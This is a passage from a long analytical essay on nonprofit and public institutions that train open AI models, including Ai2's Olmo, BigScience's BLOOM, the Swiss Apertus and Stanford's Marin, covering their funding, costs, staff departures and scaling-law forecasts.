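Lambert replies that open models matter most for basic research and for the spread of AI around the world, both of which move more slowly than the frontier. Researchers in America and China studied Meta's Llama when it was the best open model, and later moved to Qwen. He told Turing Post that open models would be an "engine for the next ten years of AI research". Researchers can still learn a great deal about how training works from a model that is nine months old.

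The reply works well for science but less well for national independence, where being behind is the problem. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that countries wanting real independence must compete using methods known to work, and calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". Lambert's estimated lag of six to nine months is for the best open-weight models, which come from Chinese companies. Fully open models such as Marin's Snowball are further behind, so a hybrid's model could trail the closed frontier by well over a year. A lag that long would seriously limit research on abilities that have only just appeared.

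### Don't companies provide enough already?

Moonshot, Alibaba, Nvidia and others already give away strong models, so a new institution might duplicate their work. In an open letter published by Microsoft (2026), companies argue that open weights increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. These benefits are real but don't require a hybrid institution. A company's open-weight model will often be the better choice for a hospital that wants to run a model on its own machines, or a chemist who wants to adapt one.

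Open models from companies are less suitable for research on training itself, since most companies don't release their training data. Companies can also change their minds. Meta was the leading American developer of open models until 2024, but by November 2025 The ATOM Project listed its future contribution as unclear. Nvidia has been one of the most important supporters since then, and Lambert, in *Interconnects*, called the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a major setback for American open models. Abecassis and colleagues expect that security agencies will eventually press companies to stop releasing their most capable models. A hybrid institution would probably face the same pressure, and one that relies on Nvidia for chips or grants is also exposed to changes in Nvidia's policy. A second source of open models would make researchers less dependent on any one company's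 plans, but they would still depend on companies to some extent.

Free access to closed models is another possible substitute. OpenAI started such a programme for academics in July 2026, and these programmes cost far less than building a laboratory. They suit researchers who need a capable tool, or who want to measure how the newest models behave and so cannot use an open model that is months behind. But the weights and training data stay hidden, so free access does not answer the questions about training that a hybrid institution would study. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* notes that safeguards can also prevent people from using a closed model to find and repair security holes in other systems.

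### One large laboratory or many small projects?

A cluster of the size The ATOM Project proposes could support 2,500 projects at once with four GPUs each, the number used by the median paper in Hao and colleagues' study. Many of those projects would produce something useful, and a few failures would do little harm. If one large training run fails, months of work on thousands of chips may be lost.

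The ATOM Project replies that small projects together cannot produce a leading model. It supports the National AI Research Resource, the American programme that shares computing and data among researchers, but says that such broad programmes don't concentrate enough chips in one place. Thousands of small groups can also share a large open model, so they all benefit from one expensive training run. This argument is persuasive if a leading open model is what the field most needs. It doesn't show that the model would produce more knowledge than the 2,500 projects, and nobody has compared the two.

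The dispute is a problem for Stanford HAI's network of centres across several continents. Pretraining works best with many chips in one place, and Abecassis and colleagues, who favour pooling computers across borders, concede that concentrated compute will keep an advantage. A network could share engineers, data and smaller experiments fairly easily, but it would probably have to choose one site for its largest runs. The other members would then depend on that site much as they depend on companies now.

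### Would another strong laboratory speed up a race?

Some people worry that companies and countries are developing AI faster than they can make it safe. A well-funded open laboratory could make this worse by giving every competitor better methods. The language of some proposals adds to this worry. The ATOM Project aims to regain American leadership from China, and Ré describes AI as a race bigger than the space race. An institution that raises money on those terms will find it hard to slow down later if its researchers see a reason to.

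CFG and Abecassis et al. hope for a "race to the top". A responsible public institution would set an example and attract researchers who dislike how companies work, and other laboratories would improve their practices to compete for staff. This could happen, but it depends on researchers caring enough about safety to give up higher pay or larger computing clusters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes an American-led public-private partnership with allied countries, which would start as a pilot, expand gradually, absorb the remaining projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. This would address the worry about competition more directly by reducing the number of competitors, but only if rival companies and governments agreed to join.

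A hybrid that stayed a year behind the leaders would put little direct pressure on them. It could still help their closest followers by publishing training methods that companies now keep secret. Research that was more useful to other scientists would also help those followers more.

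## Institutions built on grants and donated hardware: BigScience, the Swiss AI Initiative and Ai2

Three institutions have trained large open models on grants and donated hardware. BigScience did it once, in 2022, with volunteers. The Swiss AI Initiative used a national supercomputer, and Ai2 employs a permanent team in Seattle to do it repeatedly. Their histories show that bodies outside the big companies can build such models, roughly what it costs and where problems begin. They can't show what would have happened without these institutions, because the people who used their models might have managed with others. The sample is also biased toward successes, since groups that run out of money before finishing a model seldom publish a paper about it.

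### BigScience and BLOOM

BigScience was a research workshop that the company Hugging Face started in 2021 and planned to run for a year. Two French public bodies, the research agency CNRS and the supercomputing agency GENCI, gave it computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. Most of the researchers were volunteers, who chose the languages, gathered the text and debated the licence. A much smaller group trained the model with help from engineers at Hugging Face, Nvidia and Microsoft, so the project still depended on companies for its most specialised work.

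BigScience's model, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Training took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia A100 chips and used text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience released the weights, the code and a public diary of the run, including its crashes, but researchers had to apply for access to much of the training data.

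BLOOM performed worse than its size suggested. On HELM, a set of English-language tests from Stanford, it scored roughly level with the original GPT-3 and behind newer company models. Bad timing was part of the reason. BLOOM trained on about 366 billion tokens, or two per parameter. A few weeks after the run began, DeepMind published evidence that a model makes the best use of its compute with about twenty tokens per parameter. OpenAI had made the same mistake with GPT-3 but could train again, whereas BigScience had already committed its only allocation of computer time.

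The workshop then wound down, and no permanent team stayed on to build a better BLOOM. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow used a similar arrangement for BigCode, which released a programming model called StarCoder in 2023. BigScience showed that a public supercomputer and a large group of volunteers could produce a model of GPT-3's size about two years after OpenAI did, but it is much weaker evidence that volunteers could keep producing models as the field advanced.

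### The Swiss AI Initiative and Apertus

Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, launched the Swiss AI Initiative in late 2023. Public money pays for it, and its models train on Alps, a machine at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre with more than 10,000 of Nvidia's GH200 chips. The ATOM Project argues that a serious laboratory needs about that many. But Alps also serves other sciences and the national weather service, so the AI researchers can't always use the whole machine.

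They released Apertus in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained the larger model on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips at once. By the usual rule of thumb, this took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 16 times as much as BLOOM. The training text covered more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of it was in languages other than English.

The team was also unusually strict about its training data. It removed pages from sites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, even when its copy predated the request. Longpre and colleagues found that such requests were spreading quickly. Apertus shows that a developer can honour them and still train a useful large model, though not how much better the model would have been with the removed pages.

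Apertus comes with its weights, training code, checkpoints and data preparation scripts, under a permissive licence. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, cites the Swiss project as one that released everything. On general knowledge tests, the 70-billion-parameter version was roughly level with Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, which was then about a year old. Two months later, Ai2's Olmo 3 base model beat it at reasoning, code and mathematics with less than half the parameters and around a fifth of the training compute. The Swiss team cared most about covering many languages and using data that would comply with European law, which those tests don't measure. Still, the comparison suggests that choosing and cleaning the data well can matter more than a bigger machine.

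### What Ai2 released with Olmo 3

Ai2 has lasted the longest of the three. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, started it in 2014. Most of its money has come from his own company, then his estate, and now a foundation set up on his instructions. It had about 200 staff in March 2026.

In November 2025, Ai2 released Olmo 3, its largest recent family of language models, with versions of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. It also published the training data, the code and saved copies of the model from each stage of training. Lambert calls this package the "model flow" in *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models*.

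| Stage | What the model learns | Data released | Resulting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | To predict general text | Dolma 3 Mix | Checkpoints along the way |
| Midtraining | Mathematics, code and other selected skills | Dolmino Mix | Checkpoints along the way |
| Long-context training | To work with long documents | Longmino Mix | Olmo 3 Base |
| Supervised fine-tuning | To imitate worked examples | Dolci | First versions of Think and Instruct |
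| Preference tuning | To favour the better of two answers | Dolci | Second versions of Think and Instruct |
| Reinforcement learning | To improve on its own attempts | Dolci | Final Think and Instruct; RL Zero |

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, while Instruct gives short, direct replies. RL Zero is mainly for researchers. Ai2 made it by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, skipping the two stages in between, so that people can study that method on its own. RL Zero also addresses the complaint about Alibaba's Qwen models, because anyone who suspects that test questions leaked into its training data can search the data to check.

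After the family's release, Ai2 resumed reinforcement learning on its largest Think model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the improved model in December as Olmo 3.1. At $2 per GPU-hour, the extra run would have cost about $226,000. A university group with a good grant could pay for that if someone else had already funded all the earlier work.

Even Olmo 3 isn't fully traceable. Think and Instruct were trained partly on answers generated by other leading models, including closed ones. Researchers can read those answers, but if one from a closed model contains a strange belief or a biased judgement, they can't find out where it came from. RL Zero avoids this problem but is a less finished product.

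Olmo 3 Think was the strongest fully open reasoning model when it came out, but Wolfe says in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that it trailed the best models of the time. Lambert, who led much of Olmo's post-training, writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that Ai2's work is "far from the frontier in performance", even compared with models of similar size. The AI Index, however, finds that Olmo 3.1 Think matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks. Both can be true if the benchmarks cover the mathematics and coding problems that Olmo trained for and leave out much of what people use larger models for.

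Lambert thinks the best of Ai2's work is research infrastructure. In his view, Ai2 could never answer all the interesting questions about training on its own, so it publishes recipes that let others study them. He says that when he visited a leading university, many graduate students told him they were building on Olmo. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes how Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions in the training text can make a model look more capable than it is.

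Ai2 says a fully open model was essential to that study. This seems right, because researchers can't look for paraphrases in text they can't see. But Olmo itself may not have been essential, since Apertus, Marin's models and Pythia (an older family of small models with public data and checkpoints) are possible substitutes. Without Olmo, the researchers might have done a similar but less useful study on a weaker model, or on one with a less convenient record of its training.

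### The cost of the experiments

The Olmo team's $2.75 million cost figure for its largest model covers one training run with a finished recipe. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) counts the GPU-hours for the whole Olmo 3 series, including experiments and runs that never became a model. Development took 6,849,712 GPU-hours, 82% of the total, and the final runs took 1,485,329. At the same $2 per hour, development would cost almost $14 million and the final runs about $3 million.

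Ai2 uses this figure to argue for openness. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) says that closed laboratories also use a great deal of compute on experiments whose results they never publish. If a laboratory publishes what it learned, others can avoid repeating the same experiments. By Ai2's numbers, a group that started from the finished Olmo 3 recipe would save more than four hours of computing for every hour it spent on a final run.

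That is an upper limit on the saving. Some experiments only settle details of one model, and a group with different data or a different design would have to repeat many of them. A published result also saves nothing unless people read and trust it. Ai2 measured only its own work, so the estimate doesn't show how closed laboratories divide their compute. They might waste less because they have more experience, or explore more because they have the resources.

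The figure is more useful as a guide to budgets, and it supports The ATOM Project's warning about the advertised price of DeepSeek V3. A donor who paid only for the final training run would have covered less than a fifth of the computing bill and none of the salaries.

### OMAI and the new cluster

Ai2's largest outside grant is for Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science, or OMAI. (A multimodal model handles images or video as well as text.) In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation awarded the project $75 million and Nvidia added $77 million, for five years of work on open models for science.

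Nvidia is giving much of its share as B300 systems and the software to run them. A chipmaker can supply its own chips for less than customers pay, so the gift probably costs Nvidia less than $77 million. The federal share comes from a research infrastructure programme as a cooperative agreement, a grant in which the agency stays closely involved. It supports the research as well as the computing. Together, the two contributions come to about $30 million a year, roughly a sixth of what The ATOM Project's 10,000-chip cluster would cost to rent.

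Noah Smith of Ai2 and the University of Washington leads the project, with investigators at the universities of Washington, New Hampshire, New Mexico and Hawai'i at Hilo. Apart from Washington, these universities don't usually dominate AI research, so their involvement could help reduce inequality among universities. But Ai2 presents the cluster mainly as a way for its own team to build models, data and methods that everyone can use. It offers other scientists these results rather than time on the machines to test their own ideas.

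The cluster went live on 7 May 2026. It is outside Austin, Texas, according to GeekWire, and Cirrascale Cloud Services runs it. Ai2 didn't announce the number of chips, saying it cared more about how well people used and shared the machines than about scale.

Ai2 marked the cluster's opening with a list of results from OMAI, but the list is a little misleading about what the new machines had done. It included Molmo 2, which can follow objects through a video, a model that points to things in images, and a new kind of Olmo. The 8-billion-parameter version of Molmo 2 beat the first Molmo, which had 72 billion parameters, on important tests. All three results came from the grant, but Ai2's *NSF OMAI* dates them to between December 2025 and March 2026, before the cluster opened.

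Ai2's later work is a better guide to what the machines might be for. In October it released Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and so need less computation to run. It released the Olmicro family of small language models at the end of November and, on 1 December, a 4-billion-parameter research agent that searches for documents and writes up what it finds.

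Ai2's web-search agent, DR Tulu 2, is a good example of work that helps groups with less money. Such agents learn by practice, and a single training run can involve about ten million web searches, usually through a commercial service that charges for each one. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a way to collect the web pages in advance and search them locally. In one comparison, this cut the search bill from $4,548 to $17.52 and the average wait for results from 186 seconds to less than one. The finished agent beat the strongest earlier open agent by an average of 9.7 points across ten tests. Ai2 released both the model and the practice environments.

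### Departures and a change of funding

While the cluster was being prepared, Ai2 lost most of the people who made Olmo. On 12 March 2026 it announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, were leaving. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on AI at the largest scale and that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." The board had to ask whether trying to keep pace with companies was the best use of donors' money.

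Later that month Farhadi and Lebrecht moved to Microsoft, together with Hanna Hajishirzi, who helped lead Olmo, and Ranjay Krishna, who led Molmo. By May GeekWire had identified at least ten former Ai2 people there, including the core of the Olmo team. They joined a group that Microsoft had formed to build its own advanced models and rely less on OpenAI. Ai2 called this "a small number of departures". That is true for a staff of 200, but it badly understates the effect on a model-building project of losing its most experienced people within a few months.

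The loss to science was smaller than the loss to Ai2. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their professorships at the University of Washington, and OMAI's website lists Hajishirzi as the university's investigator. Everything the team had released stayed public. But teams never write down much of what they know about large training runs, and that knowledge went to Microsoft.

Lambert later left and described Ai2 as going through a "rebuild". He had nearly joined a company himself and says he doesn't blame colleagues who did, but he complains that scientists can't easily find support for ambitious public work. But Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, has returned to lead its research.

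Money seems to have played a part in the departures. Allen left instructions for the foundation that now gives Ai2 most of its support, the Fund for Science and Technology, which has $3.1 billion. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told GeekWire that the fund was replacing its general annual support with funding that Ai2 must apply for project by project. They expected it to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The fund replied that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that the fund's own plans were still in development. Hilf also said that Ai2's plans for 2026 were fully funded. The researchers therefore seem to have left because they doubted that money for large models would still be available in a few years, not because Ai2 had run out of money.

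Peter Clark, one of Ai2's first employees, took over as interim chief executive. A profile by the conference series AI Engineer that cites figures from August still lists him in that post. In a May interview published by Ai2 (2026), he named four priorities: understanding how models behave, AI tools for scientists, robotics, and environmental work. He said open models remained fundamental. Of the nine news items Ai2 posted between August and November, five were about climate, satellite images, medicine or tools for scientific research, and only two were mainly about how to build language models. News items are a poor measure of spending, but this mix of topics fits what GeekWire's sources predicted.

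### Does Ai2 still train Olmo from scratch?

Ai2 still releases new models, but apparently smaller ones. In March 2026, the month Farhadi left, it released Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model. Most language models are transformers, which compare each token with the ones before it, so long texts take a lot of computation to process. Olmo Hybrid replaces some of those comparisons with a mechanism that needs less computation and carries a compressed memory forward from token to token. In some cases it needed about half as much training data to match earlier models.

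Ai2 found that, after the second stage of training, Olmo Hybrid did better than Olmo 3 in every main area it tested, though slightly worse in a couple of others. Olmo Hybrid was a little worse at finding and using information in texts of about 4,000 tokens, but better in texts of 8,000 or more. Ai2 published the weights, checkpoints and training code. It didn't give the model the final stage of reinforcement learning that Olmo 3 received, at least in the versions it lists together.

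Olmicro, the family from November, was also trained from scratch and uses the same kind of hybrid design. Its five models share one training recipe, so researchers can vary the size and keep everything else the same. Pretraining the largest takes about 21,500 chip-hours, compared with close to a million for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Ai2 doesn't appear to have trained another Olmo of that size since. But the software it released in October would make little sense unless Ai2 or someone else meant to train large models with it, so a bigger Olmo may be coming.

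Ai2 builds some of its releases on models pretrained elsewhere. The 8-billion-parameter Molmo 2 is built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and only a smaller version is built on Ai2's own Olmo. Reusing an existing language model is sensible for a team studying video. But it means that even when Ai2 releases all of its own data, the model can still contain a language model whose training data nobody outside Alibaba has seen.

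The answer matters because universities can't do pretraining themselves. If Ai2 trained only small models, it would still be useful to people who study how training works, and Olmicro may be better than Olmo 3 for controlled experiments. But Ai2 would no longer fill the gap that proposals for large hybrid institutions are meant to address. Ai2 has shown that a nonprofit can train a good 32-billion-parameter model and explain exactly how, but after 2026 it is much less certain that it can keep a team together long enough to do so every year.

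### Trillium Labs and Current AI

Lambert next started a smaller and narrower institution. He and Tom Zick launched Trillium Labs in October 2026, with Lambert as executive director. *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026) describes it as a nonprofit for post-training. When Lambert left Ai2, he wrote that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind the leading laboratories as they had ever been, and were falling further behind.

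He lists several questions that he thinks researchers have neglected. One is how reinforcement learning improves with more compute. Teams can use well-tested formulas to predict the result of a large pretraining run from small ones, but they have no equally dependable method for post-training. Another is how developers give a model its character, and how that character affects the model's safety and people's trust in it. He also wants public collections of practice tasks, and better ways to stop models from writing thousands of words to solve an easy problem.

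A laboratory that does only post-training can avoid the largest cost, which is pretraining. Trillium can start from a model that another organisation has released, and Lambert is especially interested in training medium-sized models to do particular jobs much more cheaply than the best closed ones. But the plan needs a steady supply of good base models, and he says it isn't clear who will pay for the next generation of them. If Trillium starts from a model whose training data is secret, it may be unable to explain some of its results even if it publishes every detail of its own work. The organisation is only weeks old and has no results yet to compare with its plans.

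Current AI has far more money and a broader aim. It began at the AI Action Summit in Paris in early 2025. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it has commitments of more than $400 million. The French government provided €100 million, and the other backers include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, who used to run AI strategy at Mozilla, calls the backers funders rather than investors because they don't expect a return.

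Bdeir wants a "public option" for AI that anyone can use free of charge, as people use the web. Stanciuc gives the example of a farmer in rural India who photographs a sick plant and needs an answer in her own language, which today's models handle badly. An institution could do a lot for that farmer without training anything near the frontier, by collecting speech and text in neglected languages, as Apertus did on a large scale, and by adapting existing models.

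If Current AI decided to build large models itself, its $400 million would rent The ATOM Project's 10,000 chips for only a little over two years, with nothing left for staff. The organisation hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years, which would be enough for a serious attempt. In July 2026 it had only just started to spend the money it already had.

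## Marin and Open Athena: a university project trained in public

In 2024 Hall and Liang's first goal for Marin was to match Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, with a model whose data and code would also be public. This was a much smaller goal than a 10,000-chip laboratory. Google lent them 512 TPUs, the AI processors it designs for itself. Hall describes this as a dramatic jump in their computing power.

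The Marin team chose 8 billion parameters mainly because it had not reserved enough chip time to train a larger model, according to the project's retrospective on the run. The team also started without a settled recipe. It wound training down when its first collection of web text began to run low, then resumed on different text because more chip time had become available. It also made mistakes, such as using a setting from Llama 2 for the first 2.7 trillion tokens when it had meant to copy Llama 3.

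After about 12.7 trillion tokens, the model beat Llama 3.1 8B on 14 of 19 tests, tied on two and lost on three. Its average score was 66.6, against 65.3 for Llama. Some of the wins were tiny (74.5 to 74.4 on one test), and many of the test questions appear in the web text that both models trained on. The results therefore show that Marin had caught up with Llama, but are weak evidence that it had overtaken Llama. Marin was weaker at post-training. Its post-trained model averaged 43.8 on a separate set of ten tests, against 50.0 for a version of Llama that Ai2 had post-trained.

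### How open development works

A Marin experiment begins as an "issue", a public discussion page on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a researcher states the goal and hypothesis. The researcher then writes code that specifies the experiment and all its settings, and submits it for review. Anyone can read the code and object before the run starts. During the run, the measurements appear live on another public site. The discussion, code and measurements stay online whether or not the experiment works, according to *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

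Most of these experiments are small. In one, the team tested whether posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange could be used to train a filter to pick out good training documents. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links to the discussion and charts, and concludes that Stack Exchange seemed to work better than two other sources. A note beside it calls the result a loose end that someone should pursue. Few published papers would include a note like that, but it could save another group some time.

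The software also makes the runs repeatable. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) reports that the 8B run gave bit-for-bit identical results when interruptions forced the team to restart it. Researchers can look up exactly which text the model saw at any step, which helps them study how particular data affects a model.

The next model, with 32 billion parameters, was a harder test of working in public. The team started it in 2025 on spare chips that Google could take back at any time. On most days one person kept it going, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, should fall fairly smoothly during training, but this model's loss kept jumping up and recovering. Some people following the run told the team the model was doomed, while others thought the jumps looked acceptable. The team followed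 a tip from Luca Soldaini, who worked on Olmo, and made the software skip unusually large updates to the weights. This and similar measures made the jumps smaller but did not stop them.

After 80,000 steps the jumps became unmanageable. The team tried rebuilding part of the training state, then changing the algorithm that updates the weights, but neither worked. The team finally added QK-Norm to the model, a step that stops certain numbers in the attention mechanism from growing too large, while keeping the weights it had already trained. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens and the jumps disappeared.

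The Olmo team and Google DeepMind had already reported that QK-Norm helps with this problem. Marin's engineers knew about it but, according to their public notes, had been "too proud, too foolish to try" it. Their 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial run had both been stable without it.

The team made another mistake near the end. The model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Test questions had leaked into the training data through an old copy of a file. They were in a different format from the standard test, and training on them had made the model worse at the standard version. "We (accidentally) cheated but we cheated badly," the team wrote in its retrospective. It threw away that phase, about 1.1 trillion tokens of training, and repeated it with cleaner data and better shuffling. The GSM8K score rose from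 55 to 69.

A company that found this leak could have repeated the phase without telling anyone. Because Marin published its account, other developers can check for the same problem and learn that leaked questions can lower a score as well as raise it.

The finished model beat Olmo 2 32B on 14 of 19 tests and roughly matched Google's Gemma 3. Its average score was about three points below that of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which was much better at mathematics.

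The public audience's contribution is harder to judge. Outsiders gave the team one partial remedy and many conflicting opinions, and the change that worked was already in the research literature. According to Feuer, Snowball, released in October 2026, was the first Marin model with substantial contributions from researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena. He names two from Berkeley and one from the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany. Marin had been public since May 2025, so for well over a year outsiders mostly watched and commented. The main benefit so far is probably the record, which other teams can learn from without taking part.

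### From one engineer to ten

After the 32B run, Hall was convinced that one full-time person with borrowed machines could not go much further. Jeff Hammerbacher, the chief executive of Open Athena, offered to host the project. He had founded the nonprofit in 2024 with David Siegel, Mike Abbott and Jared Crooks to give academics access to the most advanced AI. Marin joined in mid-2025, and over the next year its full-time staff grew from one to ten.

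Liang is still a professor at Stanford. The programme for *Marin* (2026), his invited talk at the ICLR conference, also lists him as a co-founder of Together AI, which sells computing and access to open models. He therefore has both a commercial and a scientific interest in open models.

Some staff were drawn mainly by the chance to work with more people. Gonzalo Benegas, who builds DNA models at Open Athena, told Bushwick he wanted to work on larger models, which need more compute and much more teamwork than a small academic group can offer. His project, MarinDNA, adapts ideas from Marin's language models. Open Athena says the project's 1-billion-parameter model is competitive with the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 and took about 1,980 times fewer operations to train. This suggests that engineers hired to build a large language model can also help other sciences, in some cases without a large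 cluster.

The new staff spent much of their first year on software. They built a scheduler that can use chips in many places and a system that restarts a run automatically when hardware fails. Hall missed the preparations for the largest run because he was on holiday and then ill for weeks, but the team carried on without him. This is encouraging after the departures from Ai2, although a few weeks' absence is much easier to survive than the permanent loss of several leaders.

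### Predicting a large run from small ones

A team that can afford only one large run needs to know beforehand whether its recipe is likely to work. Marin finds out by training a series of smaller models. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains the pattern that makes this possible: loss falls predictably as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute. A common formula for this is

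L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the compute in FLOP, and E is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the rest of the loss by the same proportion. Engineers estimate E, A and α from the small runs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the floor is 1.6 and that runs of 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP reach losses of 2.6 and 2.4. The part above the floor has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.8, so the formula predicts that it will be 0.64 for a run of 10^23 FLOP, giving a loss of 2.24. If the large run is heading for 2.3 instead, the engineers know early that something may be wrong with the data, the software or the formula.

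Marin's forecasts have been accurate so far. For its Delphi family of models, the team predicted a run's loss to within 0.2%, though the run was 300 times larger than those used for the forecast. Before training a model with 129 billion parameters, the team published a predicted loss of 2.252, and the actual loss was slightly lower (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). Snowball and the 129B model both came within 1% of their targets, and neither run had any jumps in its loss (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*).

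In the invented example, ten times more compute lowered the loss by only about 7%, so a 1% forecast error would be about a seventh of that gain. The forecasts are still accurate enough to reveal a serious fault.

Preregistering a prediction, which means publishing it before the result is known, makes the test much stronger. A team that already knows the result can choose, even in good faith, which small runs to include, which formula to fit and which measure to report. It can also leave out a large run that failed. Marin posts its prediction on a dated public page before the run starts, so everyone can see if the prediction is wrong. Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project* says that committing to a plan in advance may reduce such problems in science generally, but that its effect has been hard to measure.

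The test was weaker in one respect for the 535B model. Open Athena said the team would keep improving the model during the run, and that the forecast was therefore a lower bound on performance. A result better than predicted would not show that the formula was right, because the improvements might have caused it. Only a worse result would clearly count against the forecast.

Three good forecasts are also a small sample. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* used simulated training results to test the usual way of calculating the uncertainty in such forecasts. Ranges that should have contained the results of larger runs 95% of the time did so only 61% of the time. Even a perfect forecast of loss leaves out a lot of what people want from a model, such as the ability to follow instructions or finish a long programming task.

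### Snowball

Snowball is a good example of how much a model's loss doesn't measure. It has 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active for each token, and it trained on 10 trillion tokens. Before post-training, it beat Marin's 32B model on the tests the team had used for that model's launch, with about a tenth of the training compute, an efficiency gain made in roughly a year.

Post-training was much messier. The team produced more than 100 versions and published how they descended from one another. The released model's family tree includes 14 versions, made with four training methods. Most versions got worse on at least some tests, even when they improved overall, so the engineers repeatedly had to decide which declines to accept.

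On the tests in Marin's public evaluation policy, Snowball had an average rank of 8.13 (lower is better). GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had 8.93. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the two models are about equal. This fits Feuer's estimate of a lag of nine to fifteen months.

The team also compared the models after adjusting for the compute each had used. Snowball came first, but its lead over the second-best model was not statistically significant. Feuer calls the method immature. If the result is roughly right, Snowball is behind mostly because it had less compute, and more chips would help. But they would only partly make up for the shortage of good public post-training data.

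### The 535-billion-parameter run

From 15 July 2026, Marin had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at CoreWeave, a cloud company. The first large run on Stanford's own research cluster used 192 of the older H100s, according to Stanford's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2*. Marin's chips came from the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the charity of Nvidia's co-founder and his wife, whose grant supports the project's computing for a year. The grant ties Marin's largest model to a donor whose fortune comes from the chips the model runs on.

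Larry Dial, who led the design, had to produce the best model he could by December. Each week the team asked whether it would gain more by making the software faster or by starting the run. Dial mostly kept to designs that had already worked in the 129B model and Snowball. He points out that a company that wants its model to be users' first choice gets little value from one that falls short of the best. A research model that is slightly worse than planned is still nearly as useful. A hybrid institution therefore has good reason to avoid risky designs, at least when it can afford only one large run.

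The training data came from 152 open datasets totaling 25.25 trillion tokens, most of them from a handful of other open laboratories. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team removed duplicates and then any document that shared a sequence of 13 words with the benchmarks it was checking. This should catch leaks like the one in the 32B run, but it would miss paraphrased questions, which can also raise scores, as the study of Olmo 3's data showed. The team then trained just over 1,000 small models on different data mixtures to find the one that would do best on benchmarks. This is a sensible way to choose data, but the benchmark scores may then somewhat overstate how good the model is at other tasks.

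To predict the loss, the team trained four more models, the largest with 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1% of the compute planned for the main run. In these small runs, the team also found that the weight updates became so large during long training that the full run might have failed. To fix this, it added a small penalty that keeps the model's output scores from growing too much. It had learned this fix in experiments with the 8B model, when the final layer's weights grew out of control.

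Dial also looked through many charts for problems he had not anticipated. One bug occurred in only about one run in ten, roughly once every 10,000 steps, and made the final layer's weights collapse. He could easily have missed it in small tests, and it would have been much more expensive to discover in the main run.

The move to Nvidia's chips also required new software. Each layer of the model contains 384 small networks called experts, and the model chooses eight of them for each token. With the method the team first planned, chips would have had to keep collecting the weights of all the experts, and the largest model that fitted had 360 billion parameters. The engineers instead wrote software that leaves each expert on its own chip and sends the tokens there. Wojdyla (2026) explains in *Expert parallelism at hero scale* that this let them train a model about 50% larger with the same number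 of active parameters. The drawback was that about 3.4% of the time an expert was full and a token had to skip it.

Even with the new software, the chips did only 21.5% of the arithmetic they could do in theory. They spent much of the rest of the time moving data and waiting. Doubling that figure would have halved the chip-hours the run needed, which is a good reason to spend some of a donor's money on engineers.

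Pretraining finished on 5 November 2026, nearly four weeks before the public deadline of 1 December. It took about eleven weeks, close to the 80 days in Dial's plan. Hall had written in early September that the run was going "almost boringly well" and matching predictions.

Post-training comes next, and Snowball's history suggests that it will be harder to plan. One of Dial's goals was to give other researchers a large model for studying reinforcement learning. Running this model would take far less hardware than running Kimi K3. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would just fit on four H100s, the median number of GPUs used per paper in Hao and colleagues' study, but training it further would take many more.

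### What the run cost

The usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token puts training compute at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion). The 18.75 trillion tokens Liang originally announced would give 2.6 × 10^24. Before the run, the team estimated 2.7 × 10^24, according to Huxiu.

| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
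| Marin 8B | 8 billion (all) | 12.7 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | Ahead of or level with Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests |
| Marin 32B | 32 billion (all) | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | Ahead of Olmo 2 32B on 14 of 19 tests |
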